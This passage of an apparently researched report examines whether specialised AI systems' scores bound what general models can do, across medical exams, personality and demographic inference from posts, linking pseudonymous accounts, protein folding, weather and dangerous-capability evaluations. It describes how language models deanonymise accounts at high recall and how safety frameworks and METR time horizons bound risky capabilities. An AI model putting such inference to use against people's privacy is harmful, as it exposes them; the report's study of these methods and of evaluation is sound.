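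The comparison is weak evidence of what specialisation does by itself, because all four specialised models come from one series, Intern-S, and Han and colleagues did not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, training or settings. The general group includes flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra, which ran with extended reasoning. It also includes three of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba employees led the study. However, Han and colleagues counted refusals by Claude models as wrong answers, which lowered the general group's average.

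### What the theorem about generalists leaves open

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* proves that a generalist with zero excess loss (no avoidable prediction error) matches every specialist. To see why, suppose task i makes up a share αᵢ of the mixture of tasks and the model's excess loss on it is Δᵢ. The average excess loss is then the sum of the terms αᵢΔᵢ. None of these terms can be negative, so if the average is zero, the excess loss is zero on every task.

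A real model has an average excess loss ε above zero, so the same sum guarantees only that Δᵢ is at most ε/αᵢ. If the mixture has 1,000 tasks with equal shares and ε is 0.01, measured with natural logarithms, the excess loss on one task could be as high as 10, which is at least as bad as guessing at random among 22,000 options. A model can therefore be almost perfect on average and still be useless at a medical task that makes up a small part of its training.

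A finite network may also be unable to make all the distinctions that its many tasks require. *Task Ecologies* proves that no training can then reduce the network's excess loss to zero. A specialist of the same size needs to make fewer distinctions, so it can still have an advantage.

A network may make a distinction internally but fail to use it in its answers. *Task Ecologies* treats this as a separate loss, which written reasoning can reduce without changing the network's parameters. Medprompt's gains may come from reducing this loss, since GPT-4's parameters stayed the same. But if a fixed network cannot distinguish two situations at all, no prompt will make it do so.

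Finally, the tasks in the training text may differ from those in the test. *Task Ecologies* illustrates this with very small models trained on code in Lisp, a programming language that relies heavily on brackets. The researcher measured how much better the models predicted correctly bracketed code than code with scrambled brackets. The difference was about zero when none of the training code had brackets, 0.46 when 10% of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. Developers of general models can similarly add medical material to their training data, but a model trained on too little of it may miss distinctions that a medical specialist makes.

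### Within a generation and across generations

The equal-resources premise can hold within a generation of models but may fail across generations. A generation here means models whose base models were trained with similar data and compute. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were both in use in 2023, but that alone doesn't put them in the same generation.

In an invented example, a general model scores 70% on a medical test, and tuning it for medicine raises this to 80%. The next general model scores 85% without tuning and 90% with it. Each tuned model beats its own base model, as the premise implies. But a forecaster who used the first tuned model's 80% as an upper bound would be 5 points too low once the next general model appeared.

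The LLaMA-7B experiments and the image questions in Zhong and colleagues' study support the premise for models of the same generation, although the specialists in both had more relevant data. The jargon study shows that specialists don't always have an advantage. Across generations, the size of the specialist's lead matters less than whether general models improve by more than that lead before the forecast's date. The records that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022 already included general models whose size had made up for their lack of tuning.

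To estimate how a specialised system built on the best base model of a future date would score, a forecaster has to predict progress in general models. The specialised score was supposed to make that prediction unnecessary. This problem doesn't arise when the score is near the maximum, such as the 98.11% on Yelp, because later models have little room to improve whatever their base. But Med-PaLM 2's score on MedQA was 13.5 points below the maximum.

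## Inferring traits and identity from text: one bound that held and one that failed

The maximum score on a medical exam is 100%, so it is clear how much a specialised system could still improve. The highest achievable score is not obvious for judging someone's personality from their Facebook posts, because the posts may not reveal enough. Specialised systems get modest scores on this task, and general models reading the same kind of text have done about as well or slightly worse.

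Older methods scored close to zero at working out which anonymous accounts belong to the same person, whereas language models found up to two-thirds of the matches. This task looks similar to inferring traits, since both involve inferring facts about an author from their writing.

### Personality from Facebook posts

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People get a score on each trait by answering a questionnaire about themselves. Researchers use a correlation, r, to measure how well a system predicts these scores. It is 0 when the predictions have no linear relationship to the scores and 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relationship.

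Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. Without task-specific training or example answers, the models read each person's latest 200 status updates, which averaged 17 words each, and rated the person from 1 to 5 on each trait. The average correlation between these ratings and the questionnaire scores was .27 for GPT-3.5, .31 for GPT-4, and .29 overall.

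A correlation of .29 is weak. If the scores and predictions follow bell curves, a model with this correlation could pick the more extraverted of two random people about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Peters and Matz compare their result with a model that Park and colleagues had trained on social media text paired with questionnaire scores. That model's correlations averaged .37, which corresponds to 62%. Peters and Matz describe the general models' accuracy as similar to that of trained models in their abstract, but as slightly lower in their discussion.

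So .37 would have been a correct upper bound for these two models. But Peters and Matz used a simple prompt to establish a lower bound on what language models can do, and they expected better prompting or fine-tuning to raise the correlation.

### Personality with newer models

Studies with newer models disagree about whether general models still match those trained for the task. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the result most favourable to general models. Seven commercial models rated people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. Their ratings agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, those of machine-learning models built for the purpose. Averaging the ratings across models gave the best agreement.

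In other studies, the trained systems did better. Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, used about 935,000 Reddit posts by people with known Big Five scores. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a small network to predict the author's scores from it. This system outperformed GPT-4o by 45% on average, measured by squared error.

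Squared error puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage because, unlike the trained network, it hasn't learned the typical scores in the dataset. A model that rates everyone exactly 10 points too high has a correlation of 1 but a squared error of 100. Maharjan and colleagues also treated each post as a separate case, although only 1,568 people wrote them. If posts by the same person were in both the training and test data, the network could have scored better by recognising authors instead of traits.

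*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of predicting personality from interviews with 518 people. GPT-5 mini, a small general model, gave weak and inconsistent predictions from a prompt alone. GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned on 80% of the interviews, reached correlations of .718 for conscientiousness and .631 for agreeableness in the better of two training runs.

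These correlations may overstate how well the tuned model infers personality. The participants came from five earlier studies, including ones of firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and the interview questions differed between studies. If the groups had different average scores, a tuned model could predict part of a person's score by identifying which study the interview came from. The test set also had only about 104 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the .718 correlation is about .61 to .80.

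*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that agreement with self-reports rose with customisation and with more sophisticated models, and that untrained language models did worst. As with the medical models, training for the task usually helps when the underlying models are comparable.

None of these newer studies repeats the Facebook test, so the bound of .37 has held there, but it has barely been tested. The bound does not hold for other kinds of text. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models reached average correlations of .44 to .45 in the best condition. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites correlations of about .25 to .40 for ChatGPT-4 on written text. *From direct scoring to cue integration*, a study of spoken responses to pictures, stresses that accuracy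 depends on the source text, the trait and the measure used to check the predictions. A forecaster therefore has to state all three with the bound.

### Age, gender and other personal facts

Text often reveals demographic facts more clearly than personality. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles. The models guessed up to eight attributes of each profile's author, such as age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

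The researchers read the profiles and labelled them by hand to produce the correct answers for this test, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. Two labellers checked about a quarter of the data independently. Where both were reasonably sure, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, which suggests that doubtful labels explain some of its apparent mistakes elsewhere.

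Staab and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with specialised systems from PAN 2018, a competition to infer an author's gender from 100 tweets. In a smaller comparison, *The Neighborhood* (Yu, Símon and Wilson, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on several thousand Reddit posts and compared it with GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned.

| Task | Specialised system | General model |
|---|---|---|
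| Gender from 100 tweets | 82.2% | 90.2% (GPT-4) |
| Gender from one Reddit post | 72% | 76% (GPT-4o) |
| Age band from one Reddit post | 66% | 41% (GPT-4o) |

The tweet comparison is inexact because Staab and colleagues had no access to the official test set. They instead drew 1,900 authors from the competition's training data, which may have been in GPT-4's training data too. Still, GPT-4 made about 45% fewer errors than the winning entry.

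Yu and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 700 posts but GPT-4o on only 100, so chance could easily explain the 4-point difference on gender, but not the 25-point difference on age. The age bands, which the researchers chose after looking at the data, may partly explain the difference on age, because only RoBERTa had training examples from which to learn how common each band was. GPT-4o's wrong answers were also often closer to the right band than RoBERTa's, but answers were scored only as right or wrong.

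### Linking pseudonymous accounts

A pseudonymous account hides its owner's name but may have a long history of posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used cases with known answers to test whether language models could tell that two profiles belonged to the same person. In one test, they took people who had publicly linked a forum account to a professional profile, removed the names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum account, and checked whether a system could restore the link. In two others, they split one person's Reddit posts into two artificial accounts, either by community or by date.

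They report recall (the share of people for whom a system finds the right match) at a fixed level of precision (the share of its guesses that are right). Language-model methods reached up to 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best other method stayed near 0%. For 1,000 people, the 68% result means about 680 correct matches and 76 wrong ones.

With professional profiles and about 89,000 candidate accounts, language models had a recall of about 55%, against 0.1% for the older method. The older method's first choice was right 5.1% of the time, but its confidence scores did not separate right choices from wrong ones well enough to reach 90% precision, so almost none of those matches counted.

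Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for real pseudonymous accounts, because people who publicly link their accounts may also reveal more in their posts. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. These problems make the 68% uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### Information that the older method did not use

The older method adapts one that Narayanan and Shmatikov used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. It needs structured data, meaning records with fixed fields such as film, rating and date. To apply it to professional profiles, Lermen and colleagues reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, so the method did not use the rest of the text.

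Discarding information can never raise the best achievable score, and may lower it a lot, because a system given the full text could always produce the reduced record itself. We would therefore learn little about the limit for the full text, even from a perfect method for the reduced records.

The film test partly supports this explanation. When Lermen and colleagues gave both methods the same extracted film titles, estimated ratings and dates, the language models' recall at 90% precision was only 8.5%. It ranged from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both accounts to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. But the language models' lead also came partly from making better use of the information they had, since more reasoning effort raised their recall on this test from 5.2% to 8.5%.

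A forecaster could have seen in advance that the older method's score was a poor upper bound. Investigators had already identified people from their posts, which showed that the text could contain enough information, so the automatic method's near-zero score was far below what was possible. Lermen and colleagues explain that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the main change is in cost.

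In another experiment by Staab and colleagues, the specialised score held up as an upper bound. The researchers trained classifiers on roughly 100,000 US census records to predict attributes such as income or place of birth from three to six other fields. GPT-4, given the same fields but not trained on the records, almost matched the classifiers on three of the five attributes. With so many examples and so few fields, a classifier can come close to learning how often each answer occurs with each combination of inputs, so its score is probably close to the best possible from those fields. GPT-4 also had no additional text that could give it an advantage.

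### How measurement error limits a correlation

Personality models already use the posts themselves, so they have no large source of unused information as obvious as the one for identity. The forecaster needs another way to judge how close .29 or .37 is to the limit. The questionnaire can help, because nobody can predict random errors in people's answers.

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that is not random error. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. If the errors in two measurements are unrelated to each other and to what is being measured, then

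observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is the highest correlation anyone could observe. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the predictions have a reliability of 1.0, the limit is √0.8, or about 0.89.

Measurement error therefore explains little of why these predictions are weak. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, removing its random error would raise Park and colleagues' correlation from .37 to .41. The questionnaire would limit correlations to .29 only if its reliability were .29², or about 0.08, which would mean that 92% of the variation in scores was random error.

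The predictions can be unreliable too. When Peters and Matz asked the same model repeatedly about the same person, its ratings correlated with each other at .73 to .96, depending on the model and trait. Combining .73 with a reliability of 0.8 for the questionnaire gives a limit of .76. But a better model could answer more consistently, so this lower figure applies only to the current system. To find a limit that applies to every system, a forecaster should set the reliability of the predictions to 1 and count only the error in the questionnaire.

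The limit can matter much more for a short questionnaire. Zhu and colleagues used one with ten questions, two per trait. If we assume its reliability for conscientiousness was 0.6, the limit would be .77, close to their tuned model's .718. The specialised score would then be a useful upper bound for the same interviews and questionnaire, provided the result holds up in a larger test.

The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated. If people describe themselves too favourably both in their posts and in the questionnaire, a system can predict some of the error, and the correlation can exceed the calculated limit. The formula also leaves out how much the posts reveal about personality, which is probably the main limit on predictions from Facebook posts. Peters and Matz found that most correlations were close to their maximum well before the models had processed all 200 updates. More posts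 of the same kind would therefore improve these models' predictions little, though a better model might infer more from each post.

### Whether agreement between methods reveals a limit

Friends of the Facebook users judged their personalities no better than the models did. Peters and Matz had friends' questionnaire ratings of 68 users, which had an average correlation of .30 with the users' own ratings. General models, a trained model and friends all scored between about .29 and .37, which might seem to suggest that personality can't be predicted much better than this.

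The friends' correlation of .30 is imprecise, because with 68 people its 95% interval runs from about .07 to .51. The friends also had different information from the models, since they knew the person and did not necessarily rely on the posts. The trained model's .37 is some evidence that the limit for social media text is above .29.

A more informative test is whether the methods make the same predictions, since two methods can have equal scores while being right about different people. Suppose two sets of predictions each correlate r with the true scores and c with each other. After putting both on the same scale, their average correlates with the true scores at

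r × √(2 / (1 + c)).

Averaging two methods that each score .29 changes nothing if they correlate perfectly with each other. The average reaches .33 if they correlate .5, and .41 if they are uncorrelated. No combination of methods can exceed the best score achievable from their combined inputs, so if averaging two methods that read the same text improves the score, neither method was at the limit. For the limit to be as low as .30, two methods at .29 would have to correlate at least .87 with each other.

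Friends' and GPT-4's ratings fall far short of that, correlating at about .28 on average. By the formula, averaging the two would give roughly .38, well above either alone. This shows that friends and models do not score similarly because of a common limit on how well anyone can predict a questionnaire. It does not show that the posts contain more information, because friends know things that the posts leave out.

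Wright and colleagues provide a closer test because their seven models rated the same material. The average of the models' ratings agreed with self-reports better than any single model's ratings did, so no single model had reached the limit. If averaging had not helped, that would have been weaker evidence that the models had reached it, because they could all have missed the same clues.

The gender competition shows that similar scores can be misleading. The top three entries at PAN 2018 scored within 1.2 points of one another, which might have suggested a limit of about 82%, but GPT-4 later scored 90.2% on similar data. The entrants all trained on the same 3,000 authors, so the shared data could have kept their scores at a similar level. The personality methods are more independent, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no training on questionnaire scores, but their results still depend on similar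 posts and on people's self-descriptions.

Agreement between the methods is stronger evidence that they are near a limit if they would be unlikely to agree otherwise. In an invented example, a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that the best methods are near the limit, and thinks they would agree 90% of the time if they were. If the methods share data and would agree half the time even if they were not near the limit, seeing them agree raises the chance to 31%. If the methods are so different that they would agree only 10% of the time by coincidence, it rises to 69%.

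## Protein structure and weather: specialised data and tool use

General models learn mostly from text, which covers medicine, mathematics and people's lives in detail but contains very little of the data used to train the best systems for protein structure and weather. Those systems learned from measured atomic positions and decades of atmospheric records, and they are still far ahead of general models working alone. But a general model that can run a specialised system can report that system's answer, so the specialised score is then closer to a minimum than a maximum for the general model.

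### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces the idea of predicting shape from sequence to Anfinsen, who established that under suitable conditions the sequence contains the information a protein needs to reach its natural shape. The best achievable score on this task should therefore be high, though in practice a system may need far more than the sequence to achieve it.

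AlphaFold 2 also uses a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up the sequences of related proteins. Positions that change together across these sequences are often close together in the folded shape. In 2020, at the 14th round of CASP, a blind test of structure prediction, AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than earlier systems. *Deep Learning-Driven Protein Structure Prediction and Design* (2025) describes how DeepMind extended it to complexes of several proteins in 2021. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Later systems that predict such complexes include Boltz-2 and, in 2026, OpenDDE.

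A common measure of accuracy is the TM-score. A program lays the predicted structure over the true one and measures the distance dᵢ between the two positions of each amino acid's central carbon atom. For a chain of L amino acids,

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²).

The constant d₀ depends on the chain's length and is about 5.3 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for 200 amino acids. An amino acid in exactly the right place contributes 1, one that is d₀ away contributes ½, and one that is three times as far away contributes 0.1. A perfect prediction scores 1.

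*Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested many systems, though not AlphaFold itself, on three sets of proteins: 334 chains from the FoldBench benchmark, 155 protein sections from CASP16, and 200 structures released in early 2025. OpenDDE scored 0.938, 0.872 and 0.958 on these sets with an alignment, but only 0.438, 0.368 and 0.370 without one. ESMFold, which replaces the alignment with a network trained on protein sequences, scored 0.869, 0.762 and 0.905.

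### General models on protein structure

Liu and colleagues also asked four leading general models to write out the coordinates of each protein's central carbon atoms, without tools. To limit the cost, they used 60 proteins from each set, none longer than 300 amino acids. The table gives average TM-scores on these proteins. Calpha, which Liu and colleagues built, is a general model with added protein training and specialised components.

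| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Calpha | 0.821 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

The four general models did little better than a random chain. Formatting errors cannot explain this, because 707 of their 720 answers were readable. Liu and colleagues used one fixed prompt, so better elicitation might help, as it did for GPT-4 on medical exams. But the gap here is far larger, with these models scoring more than 0.5 below ESMFold on a scale from 0 to 1.

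General models do better when they can answer in words. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) tested them on 12 newly released structures that had no close match among earlier ones. The models had to label each amino acid as part of a helix, a strand or neither. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled 76% of the amino acids correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 73% and Gemini 4 Neon 69%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 57%.

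The models also had to name pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. Between 19% and 37% of their pairs were right, compared with about 2% by chance. So the models can infer something about a protein's shape that may not appear in their coordinates. With only 12 proteins, though, the differences between models mean little. Mungall and Joachimiak also could not rule out that some Claude calls had access to extra context or tools.

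Neither study gives a fair comparison with AlphaFold, since neither ran it on the same proteins. The closest comparison is on a related task. Mungall and Joachimiak describe PG-LLM, a benchmark in which 13 general models ranked variants of a protein by their predicted performance in a laboratory test. The best general model beat most specialised systems that used only the protein's sequence, but not the leading specialised system.

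### Training a general model on protein data

In Calpha, Liu and colleagues gave a general model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, access to specialised protein data. They supplied it with features computed by ESM2, a language model for protein sequences, and trained it on protein tasks and about 85,000 known structures. When a user asks for a structure, Qwen produces a special token, and SimpleFold, a specialised folding network, turns Qwen's internal signals into coordinates.

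For comparison, Liu and colleagues connected ESM2 directly to SimpleFold, without the general model. This direct version scored 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917 on the three full sets, while Calpha scored 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900. Calpha was clearly worse on chains of 300 to 600 amino acids, but the results on chains of 100 to 299 were too close to tell apart. The comparison supports the equal-resources premise only weakly, because the two versions also differed in which parts were trained and for how long.

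Much of Calpha's ability came from the specialised network. In an earlier experiment, a folding network that started from SimpleFold's published values reached 0.672, while one that started from random values reached only 0.270. The protein training also lowered Qwen's accuracy on 350 MMLU-Pro questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

### GraphCast, GenCast and physical models

Traditional weather models solve physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned to predict these changes from records of past weather. It takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Its training data came from ERA5, which reconstructs past global weather by combining observations with a physical model.

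According to *ClimateLLM* (2025), GraphCast makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beats traditional models on 90% of the quantities tested. GenCast predicts a range of possible outcomes. It is more accurate than the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a physical model many times from slightly different starting states. Google has since released WeatherNext 2. However, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI weather models failed to forecast extremes unprecedented in their training data.

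*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that no agent based on a language model matches specialised systems at numerical weather prediction. There does not seem to be a fair test of general models without tools, and the size of the task makes one hard to design. Even a small version of GraphCast predicts 83 values at each of about 65,000 places, or 5.4 million numbers for each six-hour step. A ten-day forecast has 40 steps, so a language model would have to write more than 200 million numbers. A fairer test might be to give both systems the same observations and compare their predictions of a few local values.

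### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

Every forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of the current weather, and the errors grow. Suppose they double every T days, and the forecast becomes useless once they reach K times their original size. The forecast then lasts T × log₂(K) days. Each halving of the original errors adds another T days, so better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

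In the butterfly effect, which Edward Lorenz described in the 1960s, errors in small-scale air movements grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in the measurements extends the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if the first halving of the errors added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, all the halvings together could never add more than four days. If the real atmosphere behaves this way, there is a limit to how far ahead any system can forecast, whether it is physics-based, specialised or general.

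*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) collects estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted. The traditional limit is about two weeks. One newer study found that cutting errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. Experiments that compare nearly identical simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts gives some skill up to about 23 days.

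Current systems fall well short of these figures. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared predicted and actual departures from normal conditions about 5.5 kilometres up, and counted a forecast as skilful while the correlation was above 0.6. Their AI model stayed skilful for 9.1 days and Huawei's Pangu-Weather for 9.3. Both are nearly six days short of the 15-day estimate, though neither model is the newest and the estimates do not all use the same measure. Ten-day forecasts could therefore still improve considerably, so their present scores are not a safe upper bound for later systems.

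The limit itself is disputed. For past dates, Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting state until its forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. With these adjustments, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and they could still detect some skill at 33 days. They needed to know the outcome to find the adjustments, so nobody can yet use the method for real forecasts.

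The adjustments also partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. They reduced its error after four days by 62%, but when Vonich and Hakim used the same starting states in Pangu-Weather, the reduction was only 21%. The experiment shows that GraphCast can make good long forecasts from some starting states, but it is weaker evidence about the atmosphere itself.

Part of the disagreement is about why AI weather models do not show the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast movements. The models learn how these movements usually affect large-scale weather, but not the rapid growth of small errors. When Hassanzadeh's team ran the version of Pangu-Weather that predicts one hour at a time instead of 24, small errors grew much faster and forecasts stayed skilful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale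 errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather, in which case the real limit on forecasting could be much later than two weeks.

Scientists have set limits in this field too low before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that skilful forecasting from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, whereas current AI models train on about 40. So a forecaster can be fairly confident that no system will predict the weather on a particular day six months ahead, but should be much less sure that none will do so 20 days ahead.

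### How tool use reverses the bound

Tool use means that a language model calls other software, such as a folding program or a weather model. Suppose a specialised system gets a share S of the questions right. A general model passes on its answer correctly in a share r of cases, and is right in a share b of the others. The combination then scores

rS + (1 − r)b.

If S is 80%, r is 95% and b is 10%, the combination scores 76.5%. As r approaches 100%, the combined score approaches S, which becomes an approximate minimum because the general model can always use the specialised system. For example, a general model that copies Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish.

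Epoch AI expects the specialised systems in both fields to improve. Such improvements also raise the floor, because a combined system can use the better version without any change to the language model.

A combined system could beat a single run of the specialised one by choosing among several answers. On the CASP16 proteins, one prediction from Calpha scored 0.635 on average. Generating 16 predictions and picking the one most similar to the rest raised the average to 0.642, and always picking the best of the 16 would have raised it to 0.679. A general model that was good at spotting mistakes could gain part of that difference.

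In *Zephyrus*, Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025) built a weather agent in which a general model reads a question, writes a program, and runs it with access to weather records, maps, a climate simulator and Stormer, a specialised forecasting network. They tested it with five general models on 2,230 questions. The models got 13% to 18% right with text alone and 44% to 61% with the tools. Forecasting does not explain all of this gain, because the text-only models had no weather data and many questions only required looking up a value.

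Removing one tool at a time shows more clearly what the forecaster, Stormer, contributes. On medium-difficulty questions, many of which ask for a future value, one model scored 62.0% with all the tools and 28.4% without Stormer.

### Why the combination can do worse

An agent can lose accuracy by giving the specialised system poor inputs. If it ran OpenDDE without an alignment, it would get less than half the TM-score that OpenDDE can reach, even if it copied the result perfectly.

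The general model may also choose the wrong tool, or none. Varambally and colleagues found that the agent did better on two types of forecasting question after they removed the climate simulator. They suspect that the agent had sometimes used the simulator for short-term forecasts, although its instructions recommended Stormer. The evidence is thin because there were few questions of each type. With one phrasing of the request, Calpha started the folding network only 95.5% to 98.2% of the time.

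A good forecast is of little use if the model looks for the wrong thing in it. In one test, the agent was asked where extreme weather would occur. It searched for the lowest air pressure on the globe and reported a storm near Alaska and eastern Russia. The correct answer was a storm affecting more than 15 US states, but the agent never examined that storm because its pressure was not as low.

Varambally and colleagues then replaced Stormer's forecasts with the weather that actually occurred. The score on medium questions rose from 60.5% to 83.2%, so forecast errors had been lowering the agent's score. On hard questions, such as writing a weather report, the score fell from 37.8% to 34.7%. The difficulty there was in using the forecast, so a better specialised system would not have helped.

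Language models can also misstate numbers in their input. *AFDBench* (2026) tests how faithfully they describe data from WeatherNext 2 when writing forecast discussions in the style of the US National Weather Service. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.881 for faithfulness, and 0.940 after reinforcement learning.

### What the forecast has to specify

Suppose a forecaster predicts that no general model will average more than 0.8 on the CASP16 proteins by the end of 2028. If the model has to work alone, without special training on protein structures, the forecast looks fairly safe, because the best score so far is 0.224. If developers may train it on protein data and build in specialised components, the forecast is much riskier, because Calpha has already scored 0.635. If the model may call other software, the forecast is likely to fail as soon as someone connects the model to OpenDDE, which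 scores 0.872.

The forecaster therefore has to state whether the model may use tools and whether its developers may train it on the specialised data. These two conditions can overlap. Calpha, for example, calls no outside program but contains a specialised folding network. The forecaster should also state whether such a system counts as a general model.

Steinhardt's forecast about AlphaFold depended on access to data, but this is unlikely to be the main obstacle for language models, since the protein structures and the ERA5 records are public. Calpha's training on proteins, however, made Qwen worse at other questions, whereas calling a folding program leaves the language model unchanged. Developers have little reason to train general models to fold proteins unaided when good tools are available, so a bound on unaided models could hold for years simply because few people try to exceed it.

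## Ruling out dangerous capabilities: benchmarks and task-specific fine-tuning

A bound that holds only because few people try to exceed it gives little reassurance about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Before releasing a model, developers want evidence that it can't do such things. They mostly look for it by testing the model itself, but by early 2026 the best models were passing too many of the tests. Developers can look further ahead by fine-tuning a current model on one task, which turns it into a specialised system, and using its score to judge what the next general model might do without such training.

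### Upper bounds in safety frameworks

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set rules for handling models as they become more dangerous. These frameworks define capability thresholds, such as being able to automate a researcher's job. If tests show that a model is below a threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. Otherwise the developer must add stronger safeguards or wait. The case for release therefore depends partly on an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

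This kind of bound applies to an existing model and uses the model's failures as evidence. Suppose a model fails all 30 tasks in a fair sample of a dangerous kind of work. If its true success rate were q, the chance of 30 failures would be (1 − q)³⁰, which falls to 5% when q is 9.5%. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 9.5% of the time. A single success among the 30 would raise that limit to about 15%.

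The calculation needs no assumption about specialised systems or the best achievable score, but it covers only this model, this kind of task and the effort the testers made. Using a specialised system to bound a future model requires the equal-resources premise, and the bound is reassuring only if the specialised system is too weak to be dangerous. In programming contests, which draw on some of the same skills as hacking, general models passed three records set by specialised systems within 5 to 31 months, so a developer would be unwise to rely on such a bound for hacking.

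### What a task horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them by the length of the tasks they can complete, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays experts to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

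To find the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon, the predicted chance of success is

σ(b × log₂(h/t)),

where σ is the same function that Pimpale and colleagues used to turn Elo ratings into benchmark scores, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of 12 hours and an invented slope of 0.7, the model would complete 33% of 24-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks, so a 12-hour horizon does not rule out success on much longer work. The same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 3 hours.

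METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains several other limits on what the number means. The number measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run by itself. The experts who set the times know little about each project beforehand, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to an experienced one's. Success also varies a lot between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can do one particular dangerous task.

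Statisticians have also questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How the tests ran out

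In February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 60 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, a few months earlier, the upper limit had been about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks, so METR had too few failures to tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model usually failed.

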